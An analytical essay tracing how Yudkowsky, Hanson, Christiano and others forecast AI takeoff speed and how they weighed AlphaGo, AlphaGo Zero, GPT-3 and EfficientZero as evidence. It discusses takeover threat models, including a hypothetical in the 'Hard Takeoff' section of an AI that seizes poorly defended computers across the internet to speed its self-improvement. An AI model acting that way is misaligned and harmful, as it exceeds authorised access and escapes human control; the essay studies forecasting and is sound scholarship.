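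*Hard Takeoff* also compares chimpanzees with humans, but more cautiously than Yudkowsky did in 2021. He wrote that the difference "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, where a few last changes turn a fair design into an astonishing one. He allowed that the human advantage might instead come from the sum of many adaptations, and that the comparison might not apply to AI that programmers build. If it does apply, AI just below the threshold would have nearly all the necessary parts but little to show for them. Someone who expects this has no particular reason to expect jumps in the years before AI reaches the threshold.

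### Passages that point towards jumps

Other parts of *Hard Takeoff* fit better with a bumpy approach to takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that computing hardware had run far ahead of AI theory, so getting AI right could cause a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He also described an AI that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents more computing power. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve itself only ten times as fast, the extra speed could carry it past the threshold. He wrote that real life would include "all sorts of discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights". He gave these as reasons why nobody can calculate the course of a takeoff, but new ideas and spare hardware could just as well produce jumps in ordinary AI.

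Yudkowsky's list of positions from 11 December supports the same conclusion. He and Hanson disagreed about whether intelligence depends mainly on a mind's design or its contents. Yudkowsky held that it depends mostly on design, and that good design depends mostly on deep insights. If a few deep insights produce most of the progress, researchers who find one should see a jump in ability. But if the insights are worth little until researchers have found them all, ability will stay low until the end and then rise all at once. Yudkowsky's words fit both possibilities. The first makes jumps before takeoff more likely than the gradual view does, while the second makes them no more likely, and perhaps less.

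Rob Bensinger of MIRI later stated the underlying question more precisely, in a remark quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. He asked whether the road to powerful AI contains a few events in which researchers learn to do something they could not do at all before and can suddenly use their computing power much better, or many events that each have a small effect and are spread over time. Someone who expected a few large events should give jumps a higher probability in any period when researchers are making progress, unless all the important events come at the very end.

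Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect smooth early progress. He wrote that with a "stupid algorithm", increasing computing power by a few orders of magnitude produces only a linear increase in performance. His example was chess, where people seem to gain rank linearly with study time, whereas a program that searches blindly through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power for the same gains. If most AI before the threshold is stupid in this sense, and computing power grows exponentially, its performance should rise roughly linearly.

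These passages do not imply a probability of a jump in a given year, and Yudkowsky did not claim that they did. He ended the essay by saying he would "stick to qualitative predictions" and gave one, "AI go FOOM".

### The 2013 report and *Superintelligence*

Yudkowsky wrote about the subject more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on what happens when a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. His announcement, *New report*, described it as a more compact and coherent successor to the debate with Hanson, and he asked economists to work on the problems it left open. One section compares what people want to know about an intelligence explosion with what they can probably figure out.

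Evidence could in principle favour either answer to the report's central question, whether the process of reinvestment dies out or blows up. Yudkowsky emphasised historical evidence. He argued, for example, that the growth of ancestral human brains shows that larger brains brought increasing benefits to their owners, presumably because evolution was improving the wiring. That growth does not directly show how much intelligence a larger brain provides. He later described his method as using a historical observation to set a lower bound on how much output a given input yields. All this evidence concerns whether an explosion can happen at all. Years without jumps in AI would not change it, because the fossil record does not depend on AI progress.

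A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff speed a chapter of its own in his book *Superintelligence*. He defined takeoff as the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, so his conclusions about its speed do not cover AI below human level. The chapter models the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

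Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives his reasons for expecting optimization power to grow and recalcitrance to shrink. A project can buy much more hardware. Once AI reaches human level, its new abilities attract interest and investment. At a later point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the AI itself supplies much of the effort and a feedback loop begins. He concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely.

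If investors pour in money because AI has reached human level, they must have invested less before then. Christiano instead expected people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily beforehand. A surge of investment in AI that still fell well short of human ability would therefore favour Christiano's view, although Bostrom did not rule it out.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reproduces Bostrom's diagram of takeoff, in which the curve climbs at a fairly constant rate until AI reaches the human baseline and then suddenly steepens. The essay adds a curve for a fast but continuous takeoff, which steepens gradually before that point because weaker AI is already helping with the research. Neither curve contains a capability jump before human level. A score that rises by ten points every year fits Bostrom's curve, and one that rises by ten, then twelve, then fifteen fits the other.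 Observers would need to look for acceleration instead of jumps to tell the two views apart. However, the diagram is only a sketch, and Bostrom may have drawn a steady climb because he had no reason to draw anything else.

### What the gradualists expected

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he had a skilled team building them. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding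 and the team had dispersed.

Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Applied to AI, this suggests steady improvement by many developers, with nobody far ahead for long. He also listed conditions that would let one competitor beat the rest by a wide margin, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that would prevent it, such as information leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added several more. He focused on how competitors' designs differ, how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, and how early wins make later ones easier. He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart had not.

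Hanson thought that many factors usually develop together and add up to exponential growth, "with rare jumps to faster growth rates". He counted at most three cases in human history in which tools improving one another had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. The jumps he had in mind affect whole economies. It would count against his view if one laboratory used a secret method to leap far ahead of all others, or if one pulled steadily away from its rivals without any jump. He also expected brain uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, to matter more than it has so far. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

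Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, from February 2018, is the most explicit of the texts, because he wrote it to argue about what happens before superintelligence. Besides the test based on world output, he made several predictions that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021. He expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He also expected AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy to come between the AI of 2018, which took a long time, and powerful AI, which would take very little. Finally, he expected AI that could raise economic growth to perhaps 50 per cent a year to arrive years before any AI that could raise it to 100 per cent.

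He expected heavy investment because he thought that if somebody could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody else could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world. Yudkowsky replied that this argument assumes there are no sharp thresholds, which was the point in dispute. If ability explodes past a certain point, half the money might buy a system that does very little.

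Christiano dated nearly all of his predictions relative to the arrival of powerful AI, not by calendar year. If such AI arrives in 2060, the economy could look quite ordinary in 2024 on his view too. But two of his more general claims apply to any period. He wrote that AI applications had so far depended relatively little on key insights, and that technologies tend to improve steadily on the features people optimise. Together these claims imply few jumps on measures that developers care about. He added that features nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time", so he could consistently dismiss a jump on a neglected measure. That exception is reasonable, but gradualists can abuse it by deciding only after a jump that nobody had been trying to improve that measure.

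The same essay limits how much the chimpanzee comparison can support an abrupt takeoff. Christiano attributes the gap between chimpanzees and humans to a lack of selection for technology. Suppose this explanation has a probability of one quarter on the gradual view and, if true, makes the gap unsurprising. The gap then has a probability of at least about a quarter on the gradual view and at most one on the abrupt view, so the likelihood ratio cannot be much above four. Someone who began with even odds should then give the abrupt view a probability of no more than about 80 per cent. Yudkowsky objected that theories built to excuse the few contrary facts often start with low probabilities. If Christiano's explanation had a probability of one twentieth, the ratio could rise to 20.

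In 2018, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a discontinuity around the development of human-level AI. None convinced her that a discontinuity was more likely with AI than with any other technology. Since large discontinuities are rare in technology generally, her conclusion implies that they should be rare in AI too. But she was considering the arrival of human-level AI, so smaller jumps in the years before it would not have contradicted her.

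There is also weak evidence of a more specific gradualist expectation. In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo recalled that Christiano was optimistic about language when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018. Ngo did not know how far OpenAI had got by then with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, so Christiano may have seen early results. Being optimistic about language is also different from predicting smooth progress in it.

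### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

Yudkowsky told Ngo that no particular advance predictions came to mind for the period from around 2008 to 2015. The scale, the debate with Hanson and the 2013 report all date from that period. So by his own account he had not used those works to forecast particular abilities, and readers should be reluctant to read such forecasts into them.

Yudkowsky did expect AI to have little effect on GDP until it can bypass the human economy entirely. When he and Ngo discussed whether people would smooth out AI's effects by doing whatever it could not yet do, he said that something like this was part of his reason. Earlier systems would each add one thing that people cannot do, or do much worse. Companies would build industries that rely mostly on people and use AI for that one thing, collect the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious.

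Several years of AI-driven growth at 20 per cent would contradict this claim. It also fits the 2008 picture, in which self-improvement either gets stuck or explodes. But the claim is about economic growth and doesn't cover jumps in ability, because an AI could leap ahead at mathematics or protein folding without changing GDP. Yudkowsky also allowed for exceptions, saying in his comments on *Takeoff speeds* that he could not rule out huge effects from a shallower kind of AI, though he saw no particular reason to expect them.

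Yudkowsky told Ngo that it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AGIs that converse like people and are ambitious enough to run their own companies, but are still not much good at science. This is among his clearest statements about the last stage before superhuman AI. Other attempts to find a test failed. Ngo asked about narrow AI that writes well-reviewed scientific papers, but Yudkowsky's view did not rule it out, because he thought many published papers contribute nothing to science. Ngo called the position reasonable but said it made opposing predictions harder to find.

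All of these statements date from 2021, two years into the period being tested. They can count as predictions about later years, but they are only indirect evidence of what Yudkowsky would have said in 2018.

### Reading forecasts into arguments

Most of these writers were trying to show that something was possible or dangerous, and such arguments often include scenarios that the writers would not bet on. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that when he gives a concrete example to show that smooth technical progress need not have smooth effects, people treat that example as the basis of his whole outlook. The AI that takes over poorly defended computers in *Hard Takeoff* is one such example. It would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction because nothing similar had happened by 2024, or to credit him with foresight if something had.

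Opponents' summaries are even less reliable. Hanson described the 2008 scenario as taking a week, while Yudkowsky's own version took years and ended with a final burst. In 2018, Christiano described the abrupt view as growth accelerating from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30 per cent. Yudkowsky rejected that too, since he expected ordinary growth until everyone died. A critic who relied on either summary would be testing a view that Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of abrupt takeoff, did not hold.

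In 2017, in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that he would no longer frame the subject around an AI that rewrites itself. He preferred the general question of how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and further improvement, and he mentioned recent progress at Go as an example. This broader theory covers ordinary AI systems, so their progress can count for or against it. Such progress was harder to count against a theory about self-rewriting machines, which nobody had yet built.

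Later restatements can make an old view sound more definite than it was. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic scenario as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, in a world "generally much like today's". This scenario clearly implies little change before takeoff, which matches much of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. But we can't infer from it what he would have said then about any particular year, and his remarks on deep insights and spare hardware suggest less even progress.

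The pre-2020 texts therefore give only weak support to the premise that believers in abrupt takeoff expected early jumps. Better evidence has to come from how those believers reacted when AI did something surprising. In the table, "explicit" means the author stated the expectation, and "implied" means inferring it requires an added assumption.

| Text | Date | Expectation about AI before takeoff | Strength |
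|---|---|---|---|
| *My Childhood Role Model* | May 2008 | Quick passage through the human range | Implied, if progress in design is steady |
| Hanson's posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Nov–Dec 2008 | Many small improvements, with no developer far ahead | Implied |
| *Hard Takeoff* | Dec 2008 | No long period of moderate self-improvement | Implied |
| *Hard Takeoff* | Dec 2008 | Jumps from new insights or spare hardware | Weakly implied |
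| Yudkowsky's replies in Hanson and Yudkowsky | Dec 2008 | Some years of development before a critical point | Explicit, without detail |
| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | 2013 | None that Yudkowsky recalled in 2021 | Absent |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Steady progress, with a surge of investment only after human level | Implied |
| Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* | Feb 2018 | Heavy investment and large economic effects | Explicit, but undated |
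| Grace's review for AI Impacts | 2018 | Discontinuities as rare as in other technologies | Implied |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky | 2021 | Little effect on GDP before AGI | Explicit, but after 2019 |

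## How actual jumps were counted, from AlphaGo to EfficientZero

Several AI systems surprised people between 2016 and 2021, and Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all wrote about what they thought those surprises showed. Their reactions are a better guide than the older essays to how they would have treated jumps after 2019. Each reaction belongs either to Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson over whether one team could pull far ahead of everyone else, or to his dispute with Christiano over whether useful abilities improve in small steps or in leaps.

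### AlphaGo, 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. An earlier version had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, though DeepMind did not disclose that match until January.

Estimates differ on how far AlphaGo was above trend. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took two years. In 2021, Christiano used almost the same rate but thought the programs had needed to gain fewer ranks. By his figures, the best programs of 2012 were at four or five dan on the amateur scale, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five ranks stronger, with one of those ranks coming from extra computing power. On those figures, AlphaGo was only slightly early.

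Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched for a measure on which AlphaGo would look predictable in hindsight. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that the older programs' method, which judged a position by playing out many random continuations, had stalled. Even in 2021, that method on its own was far weaker than human champions. Branwen argued that a line drawn through the older programs passes close to AlphaGo only because DeepMind found something new in time.

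Accounts of how surprising the win was also differ. Yudkowsky recalled in 2021 that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting tournament records, had given AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee. A reader found that shortly before the match the forecasting site Metaculus gave it 64 per cent and Good Judgment Open gave it 65 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that neither site limited its figure to superforecasters. Another reader suggested that forecasters had made their large revision in January, when AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was announced.

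Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, counted the result against Hanson. One company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else, even though it had published the recipe for the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind reused one well-known search technique and built most of the rest itself, rather than buying parts from the companies that sold Go programs. AlphaGo's core also resembled an earlier DeepMind program that had learned dozens of Atari games from screen pixels, with no adjustment for each game. Hanson had expected AI companies to trade specialised components. When Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that none of them did, Hanson replied, as Yudkowsky remembered it, that this would change as AI improved. AI had since improved, but companies still weren't trading components.

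In the same post, Yudkowsky went beyond his dispute with Hanson and claimed that the more powerful AI becomes, "the more it makes big jumps driven by big insights". He thought AI was already starting to enter a "jumpy unpredictable phase", although it was not yet improving itself. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to get from the first landing to an overcrowded planet. He offered AlphaGo as a possible rough illustration of what might happen later with a more general algorithm: an exciting result appears, a company pours in researchers and computing power, and five months later something much bigger happens.

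This supports the first premise of the one-sided counting charge much better than anything he wrote in 2008. If jumps become more common as AI grows more powerful, there should have been more of them between 2019 and 2024 than before 2016. So anyone who held this view in 2016 had to count a quiet period after 2019 as evidence against it, even if AI was not yet improving itself.

Yudkowsky also counted a result against his own view. While AlphaGo was winning the third game, he posted an argument that AI spends very little time near human level. He wrote that there had been a time when AI was about as good as the best Go players, and "it was a week in late January". After AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some strange, poor moves, he added a note saying that the loss had surprised him and at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought that the period in which a machine is partly superhuman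 but still beatable might be longer than he had assumed.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo was not clearly unusual. Individual products often improve in lumps, and a small team working in secret can gain a lot from one good idea, but big lumps are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones. Nations grow much more steadily than firms because their growth combines the work of many teams. A Go program is as narrow in scope as an ordinary software product, while an AI with human-level ability across the economy would have a scope more like a nation's. Hanson therefore expected many teams and firms to build such an AI, with a lot of sharing and none far ahead of the others.

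A reader of Hanson's reply gave an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. A program had recently beaten the best human players after gaining about 400 rating points in a year. That gain came mostly from small improvements. About two changes added roughly 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less.

Hanson argues that a jump in one narrow product is about equally likely whether he or Yudkowsky is right, so AlphaGo should barely change anyone's mind. By the same reasoning, years of steady progress on narrow tasks can't count in his favor. He said he would be persuaded if believers in a local takeoff collected data on many software projects and showed that some class of AI programs had wider scope and lumpier gains than software usually has. This is a fairer test than a single famous case because it must include the unremarkable projects.

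### AlphaGo Zero, 2017

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go from the rules by playing against itself, without any human games. It became superhuman after three days and ended up stronger than every earlier version. It was also simpler, because it used a single neural network instead of the earlier AlphaGo's separate networks for proposing moves and evaluating positions.

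Even Christiano put AlphaGo Zero far above trend. He converted the results to Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress at the usual rate, made in about five. He estimated that it was about ten years ahead of trend, after allowing for better hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate rating gaps.

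By his own estimate, AlphaGo Zero was a capability jump, but he did not think it was a problem for his view, because very few people had been working on Go and he expects leaps in neglected fields. He added that if AI improved itself the way AlphaGo Zero improved at Go, takeoff would be extremely fast. He doubted this would happen, because by then AI research would be one of the most heavily funded activities in the world.

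In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written before Christiano's essay on takeoff, Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero evidence for his position over Hanson's. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to keep any one AI from racing ahead. Go players had built up their knowledge over centuries, yet AlphaGo Zero became stronger when DeepMind discarded all of it. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. If Hanson's new defence was that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down so that both could watch for evidence about it.

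Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not foreseen any of this. He "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains", because reality turned out to be more extreme than his position. An event that surprises two people can still favour the one who gave it the higher probability. If Yudkowsky had given AlphaGo's success a probability of 20 per cent and Hanson had given it 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would have been 4 in Yudkowsky's favour, even though both thought success unlikely. But Hanson gave no such figure, and he maintained that such results were ordinary on his view.

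Yudkowsky next argued that AlphaGo Zero counted as evidence, although most of his case in 2008 had concerned self-improvement and the leap in generality from apes to humans. AlphaGo Zero did not rewrite its own methods, and it could only play Go. But Yudkowsky wrote that this "doesn't mean we can't get info about speed of capability gains without self-improvement". In two years, Go programs had gone from losing to every professional to being too strong for the contest to be interesting. He thought the debate could "start to settle for fast capability gains" before AI reached the stages he had considered most important.

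That is hard to reconcile with the nuclear pile comparison he used in 2021, which implies that smooth progress below the threshold is no evidence about what happens above it. By conservation of expected evidence, if AlphaGo Zero's rapid progress is evidence about how fast AI can gain ability, then slow progress by a similar system would have been evidence too. A defender who uses the nuclear comparison to dismiss evidence from the years after 2019 therefore has to give up AlphaGo Zero as evidence as well.

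Yudkowsky's remark implies that evidence from before the threshold can count, but smooth progress counts mainly in his dispute with Christiano. He was writing about speed and simplicity, and progress can be fast without being sudden. If AI had gone from poor to superhuman at many tasks between 2019 and 2024 by small, regular steps, that would still favour "fast capability gains" over Hanson's expectation of slow, scattered progress. In the dispute with Hanson, the opposite of AlphaGo Zero would have been a strong system assembled from many companies' specialised parts, and smooth progress need not involve such a system.

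Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He expected others to follow, but he doubted that a small set of them could ever do most of the work in the economy, which in his experience required complicated combinations of tools. A commenter objected that he had listed only reasons why the evidence might not apply. Hanson replied that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as the step from *N* such tools to *N* + 1.

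One comment under his reply explained how a striking event can be evidence and still leave people's beliefs where they were before the quiet period that preceded it. A large terrorist attack is evidence that attacks are becoming worse, but every day without one is weak evidence that they are becoming milder. Large attacks happen occasionally even if nothing has changed, and one may only cancel out the many quiet days before it. By the same reasoning, a person who counts AlphaGo Zero in favour of big insights must also count against them all the months in which no laboratory found one.

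Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, said they would change their mind if there were a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend, but it was only one data point.

### GPT-3, as people discussed it in 2021

GPT-3 fits that commenter's description. OpenAI kept almost the same design as GPT-2, made the model much larger and got a much wider range of abilities. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 in his own favour in his dispute with Hanson, which he also blamed for making him "much too conservative" about how soon AI would arrive and how early it would generalise. But he noticed that, much more than in 2008, many recent results had come from huge spending on computing power, which Hanson had stressed all along.

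Whether GPT-3 was above trend depends on the measure. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Progress looked continuous on that measure. But *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Branwen's complaint that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with" its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. GPT-3 impressed people because it could do things GPT-2 couldn't.

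Branwen thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the trend had continued, which shocked nearly everyone who had dismissed simply making models bigger. So a result can be on trend and still be a surprise if most people expected the trend to end. That kind of surprise supports the people who were willing to extrapolate. GPT-3's new abilities are harder to count as evidence for either side because, as another participant put it, nobody seems to have predicted them.

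Yudkowsky raised the same problem with Christiano, asking how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and whether the measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt. Christiano preferred to look at practical uses and their economic value. He pointed out that a hundredfold increase in spending ought to buy a lot of progress, and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". Yudkowsky agreed that it had very few uses, comparing it to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations and is therefore almost worthless. Measured by economic value, GPT-3 was no jump, and Christiano said it was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had.

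Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view, which Yudkowsky thought was close to Christiano's. But it had not convinced him that developers could reach human-level performance by enlarging the same design from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 300 trillion.

He therefore counted the same system as evidence for his view over Hanson's and, slightly, for Amodei's view over his own. This is consistent as long as he keeps the disputes separate, but he mixed them when he told Christiano that people who accept arguments like Hanson's are caught off guard by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano had not defended those arguments, and he replied that he found AlphaGo very unsurprising.

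### The October graph and EfficientZero, 2021

On 19 October 2021 Yudkowsky posted a link to a tweet that had struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". The tweet, by the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, included a graph of progress on AI benchmarks. Yudkowsky later said the graph showed record results in several areas, most of which were not very profitable.

Two weeks later Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little practice. This result seemed to point much more strongly the other way. If it was true, he wrote, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, the paper that introduced EfficientZero, reports that after two hours of play per game the program's scores averaged 194.3 per cent of a human player's, with a median of 109.0 per cent. Yudkowsky thought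 the case especially important because he regarded this line of research as the main contemporary route towards AGI.

EfficientZero was a modified version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans by searching through moves inside that model. MuZero trained its model only on rewards and on judgements about good moves and positions. These signals carry little information per frame. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* lists three changes. The most important one in the discussion was training the model to predict the next state of the game and checking the prediction against what happened. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher in the discussion, called this "a super obvious thing to do" and wondered why DeepMind had not done it.

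The participants first had to work out how large the gain was. Yudkowsky noticed that MuZero trained on 200 million frames and EfficientZero on about 100,000, a 2,000-fold difference, but MuZero also reached higher scores. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noted that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous record holder after the same amount of play. Yudkowsky replied that scores were the wrong unit. He wanted to know how much more play the older method would need to match EfficientZero's score.

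Branwen estimated the gain from a graph. After 200,000 frames, a version of MuZero that reused its past experience reached about 50 per cent of human performance, and EfficientZero reached about 190 per cent. If the older program kept improving at the same rate, it would need 190/50 = 3.8 times as many frames, or about 760,000, to match EfficientZero. The estimate is rough because learning curves usually flatten, which would make the true gain larger. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who said the team had not had the resources to measure it.

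EfficientZero's roughly fourfold gain was not far from earlier gains. Christiano guessed that the gain had been twofold the previous year and fourfold the year before that. A researcher who had written a paper on trends in sample efficiency, the amount of practice a program needs, thought the result was a bit more than he would have expected that year but not extremely off trend. In 2016, AI experts had given even odds that by about 2021 a program would beat human novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. EfficientZero had either done that or come close.

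Christiano also questioned whether MuZero was the right comparison, since it did not hold the record for learning from little practice even when it came out. By late 2020 the record belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group, which predicted future states but did not plan by search. Just combining SPR's method with MuZero's would have beaten both, and he thought most academics in the field would have said so. EfficientZero's result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had worked hard on the problem in 2020 and failed. In that case he might have given a new team of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress.

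Christiano did not accept that his view had to "defy or excuse" the event, as Yudkowsky had put it. He thought a jump was less likely the more people worked on a measure and the slower its earlier progress had been, but that the probability never reached zero. He said Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing isolated events to which Christiano would have given perhaps 10 per cent. Yudkowsky would have to show that he gave such events a higher probability and therefore gave a lower one to "the 90% of boring stuff". Christiano added that 10 per cent was probably too low for EfficientZero itself.

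Ngo thought this explanation might still weaken Christiano's position somewhat. DeepMind believed that learning efficiently and playing Atari were both steps towards AGI. If progress is smooth because people work directly on what matters, it is surprising that DeepMind had neglected this problem. Christiano answered that learning these games in two hours was not an interesting problem even within the field, and that DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years.

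### Yudkowsky's symmetry argument

Yudkowsky then applied the rule against one-sided counting to his opponents. He argued that if people should not learn much from EfficientZero because too few researchers had been working on the problem, they should not learn much from most of the October graph either. Most of its records came from areas with little profit, so Christiano's theory predicted little about them.

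The argument is sound against anyone who dismisses jumps because they happened in neglected fields. Suppose a gradualist says that jumps in such fields are as likely on the gradual view as on the abrupt one. Then years without jumps in those fields are also equally likely on both views, and the gradualist can't count them as support. Only fields with heavy investment would provide evidence. That would exclude a lot of evidence, since in 2021 Christiano considered even language models far less competitive than the technology that will lead to transformative AI.

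This argument has less force against Christiano's position, because he did not say that neglect makes the two views equivalent. He gave a jump on this benchmark a modest probability and thought Yudkowsky's probability might be higher. If Yudkowsky's expectations were even a bit more spread out than his own, he said, EfficientZero was "definitely evidence" for Yudkowsky. He wanted to give that evidence its proper weight and do the same for unsurprising results. He also replied that most things improve gradually when people work on them a lot. That claim is about effort, so it also covers many unprofitable benchmarks.

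Yudkowsky also worried that if a field can jump ahead because nobody worked on it for two years, the field that finally produces AGI might be one of those. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research, and Christiano agreed that something like this was essential to it. Christiano said that as research gets closer to transformative AI, even one large surprise from an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would have been "actually for real surprised rather than 10% surprised" if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial for useful robots.

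A commenter on the transcript objected that whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was not. After any leap, someone can define the field narrowly enough to say that hardly anyone had been working on it. Christiano answered that he expected sudden leaps by unexpected technologies to make up a small share of total progress, however broadly one defined the field. That claim is harder to save by redefining the field after a leap, because testing it requires counting ordinary progress as well as leaps.

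Yudkowsky and Christiano each complained that the other would not commit to testable predictions. Yudkowsky said that whenever he suggested an event that might test Christiano's view, he heard that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI, including benchmark scores, translation and robotics. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own view, which holds that most of the future is not very predictable, was just as hard to test.

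### Whether "an iota" and "falsifying" can both be right

Counting a smooth graph as an iota of evidence and a jump as a refutation can be even-handed, although it looks one-sided. When jumps are rare on both views, one jump should change a credence much more than one ordinary result. Yudkowsky made this point himself later that November. He wrote that if progress is jerky even before takeoff, Christiano will win a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky will win back more "once every year or two".

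Suppose that large jumps come every 18 months on average in a jerky world and every 15 years in a smooth one. Someone who starts at 50 per cent for the jerky world should go to about 91 per cent after seeing a jump. A week without one should lower the 50 to 49.7 per cent, a change small enough to call an iota, but a whole year without one should lower it to about 35 per cent. The October graph showed records from several areas, so if those areas were independent and both views implied predictions about them, it was worth more than an iota. Yudkowsky could defend calling it an iota only by saying that the areas were too neglected to matter, which is the excuse he denied Christiano in his symmetry argument.

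"Falsifying" is harder to justify. If Christiano gave the event a probability of at least 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio against him could be at most 10, even if the opposing view made the event certain. If Yudkowsky gave it 30 per cent, the ratio would be at most 3, which would raise the probability of his view from 50 per cent to no more than 75 per cent. The word would fit an event that Christiano considered nearly impossible, such as a hundredfold gain on a problem that DeepMind had tried hard to solve.

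On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim as soon as Branwen's estimate appeared. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his own fault, because he had first thought the gain was tenfold or a hundredfold. He said a fourfold gain over two years was "standard software improvement speed" and did not challenge Christiano at all, but he was not yet sure that the estimate was right.

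DeepMind then published similar results that it had evidently already been working on, so an outside team had not overtaken it. Barnes heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the key idea before it focused on learning from little data, had seen no benefit and had then ignored it for a while. On 26 November Christiano noted that the gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky had thought, that DeepMind had comparable results, and that DeepMind had apparently not cared much about this benchmark. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if just one of these had turned out his way. Since all three had, he thought he deserved some credit, and he said he should collect some whenever an event proves boring.

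Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him "you win a Bayes point". He had previously said the fourfold gain was no challenge to Christiano, but now he counted it in Christiano's favour. The rule requires this because on 3 November the gain might still have been enormous, which was likelier on Yudkowsky's view than on Christiano's. An enormous gain would therefore have favoured Yudkowsky, so an ordinary one had to favour Christiano. Yudkowsky also blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news, which tends to look less impressive on closer inspection. This is a rare case in which someone said what a jump would show, learned that it was not much of a jump, and then counted that as evidence for the other side.

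He had meanwhile told Karnofsky that a tenfold gain in efficiency could drive the jumpy progress he had in mind, but that he thought disaster was much more likely to begin when an innovation made a previously infeasible step possible with a lot of computing power. In the story he was drafting, Google publishes a technique that looks like a 20 per cent improvement, and another project adapts it so that an AI can keep learning as it runs. Someone watching the benchmarks for jumps would have seen nothing unusual in Google's published result.

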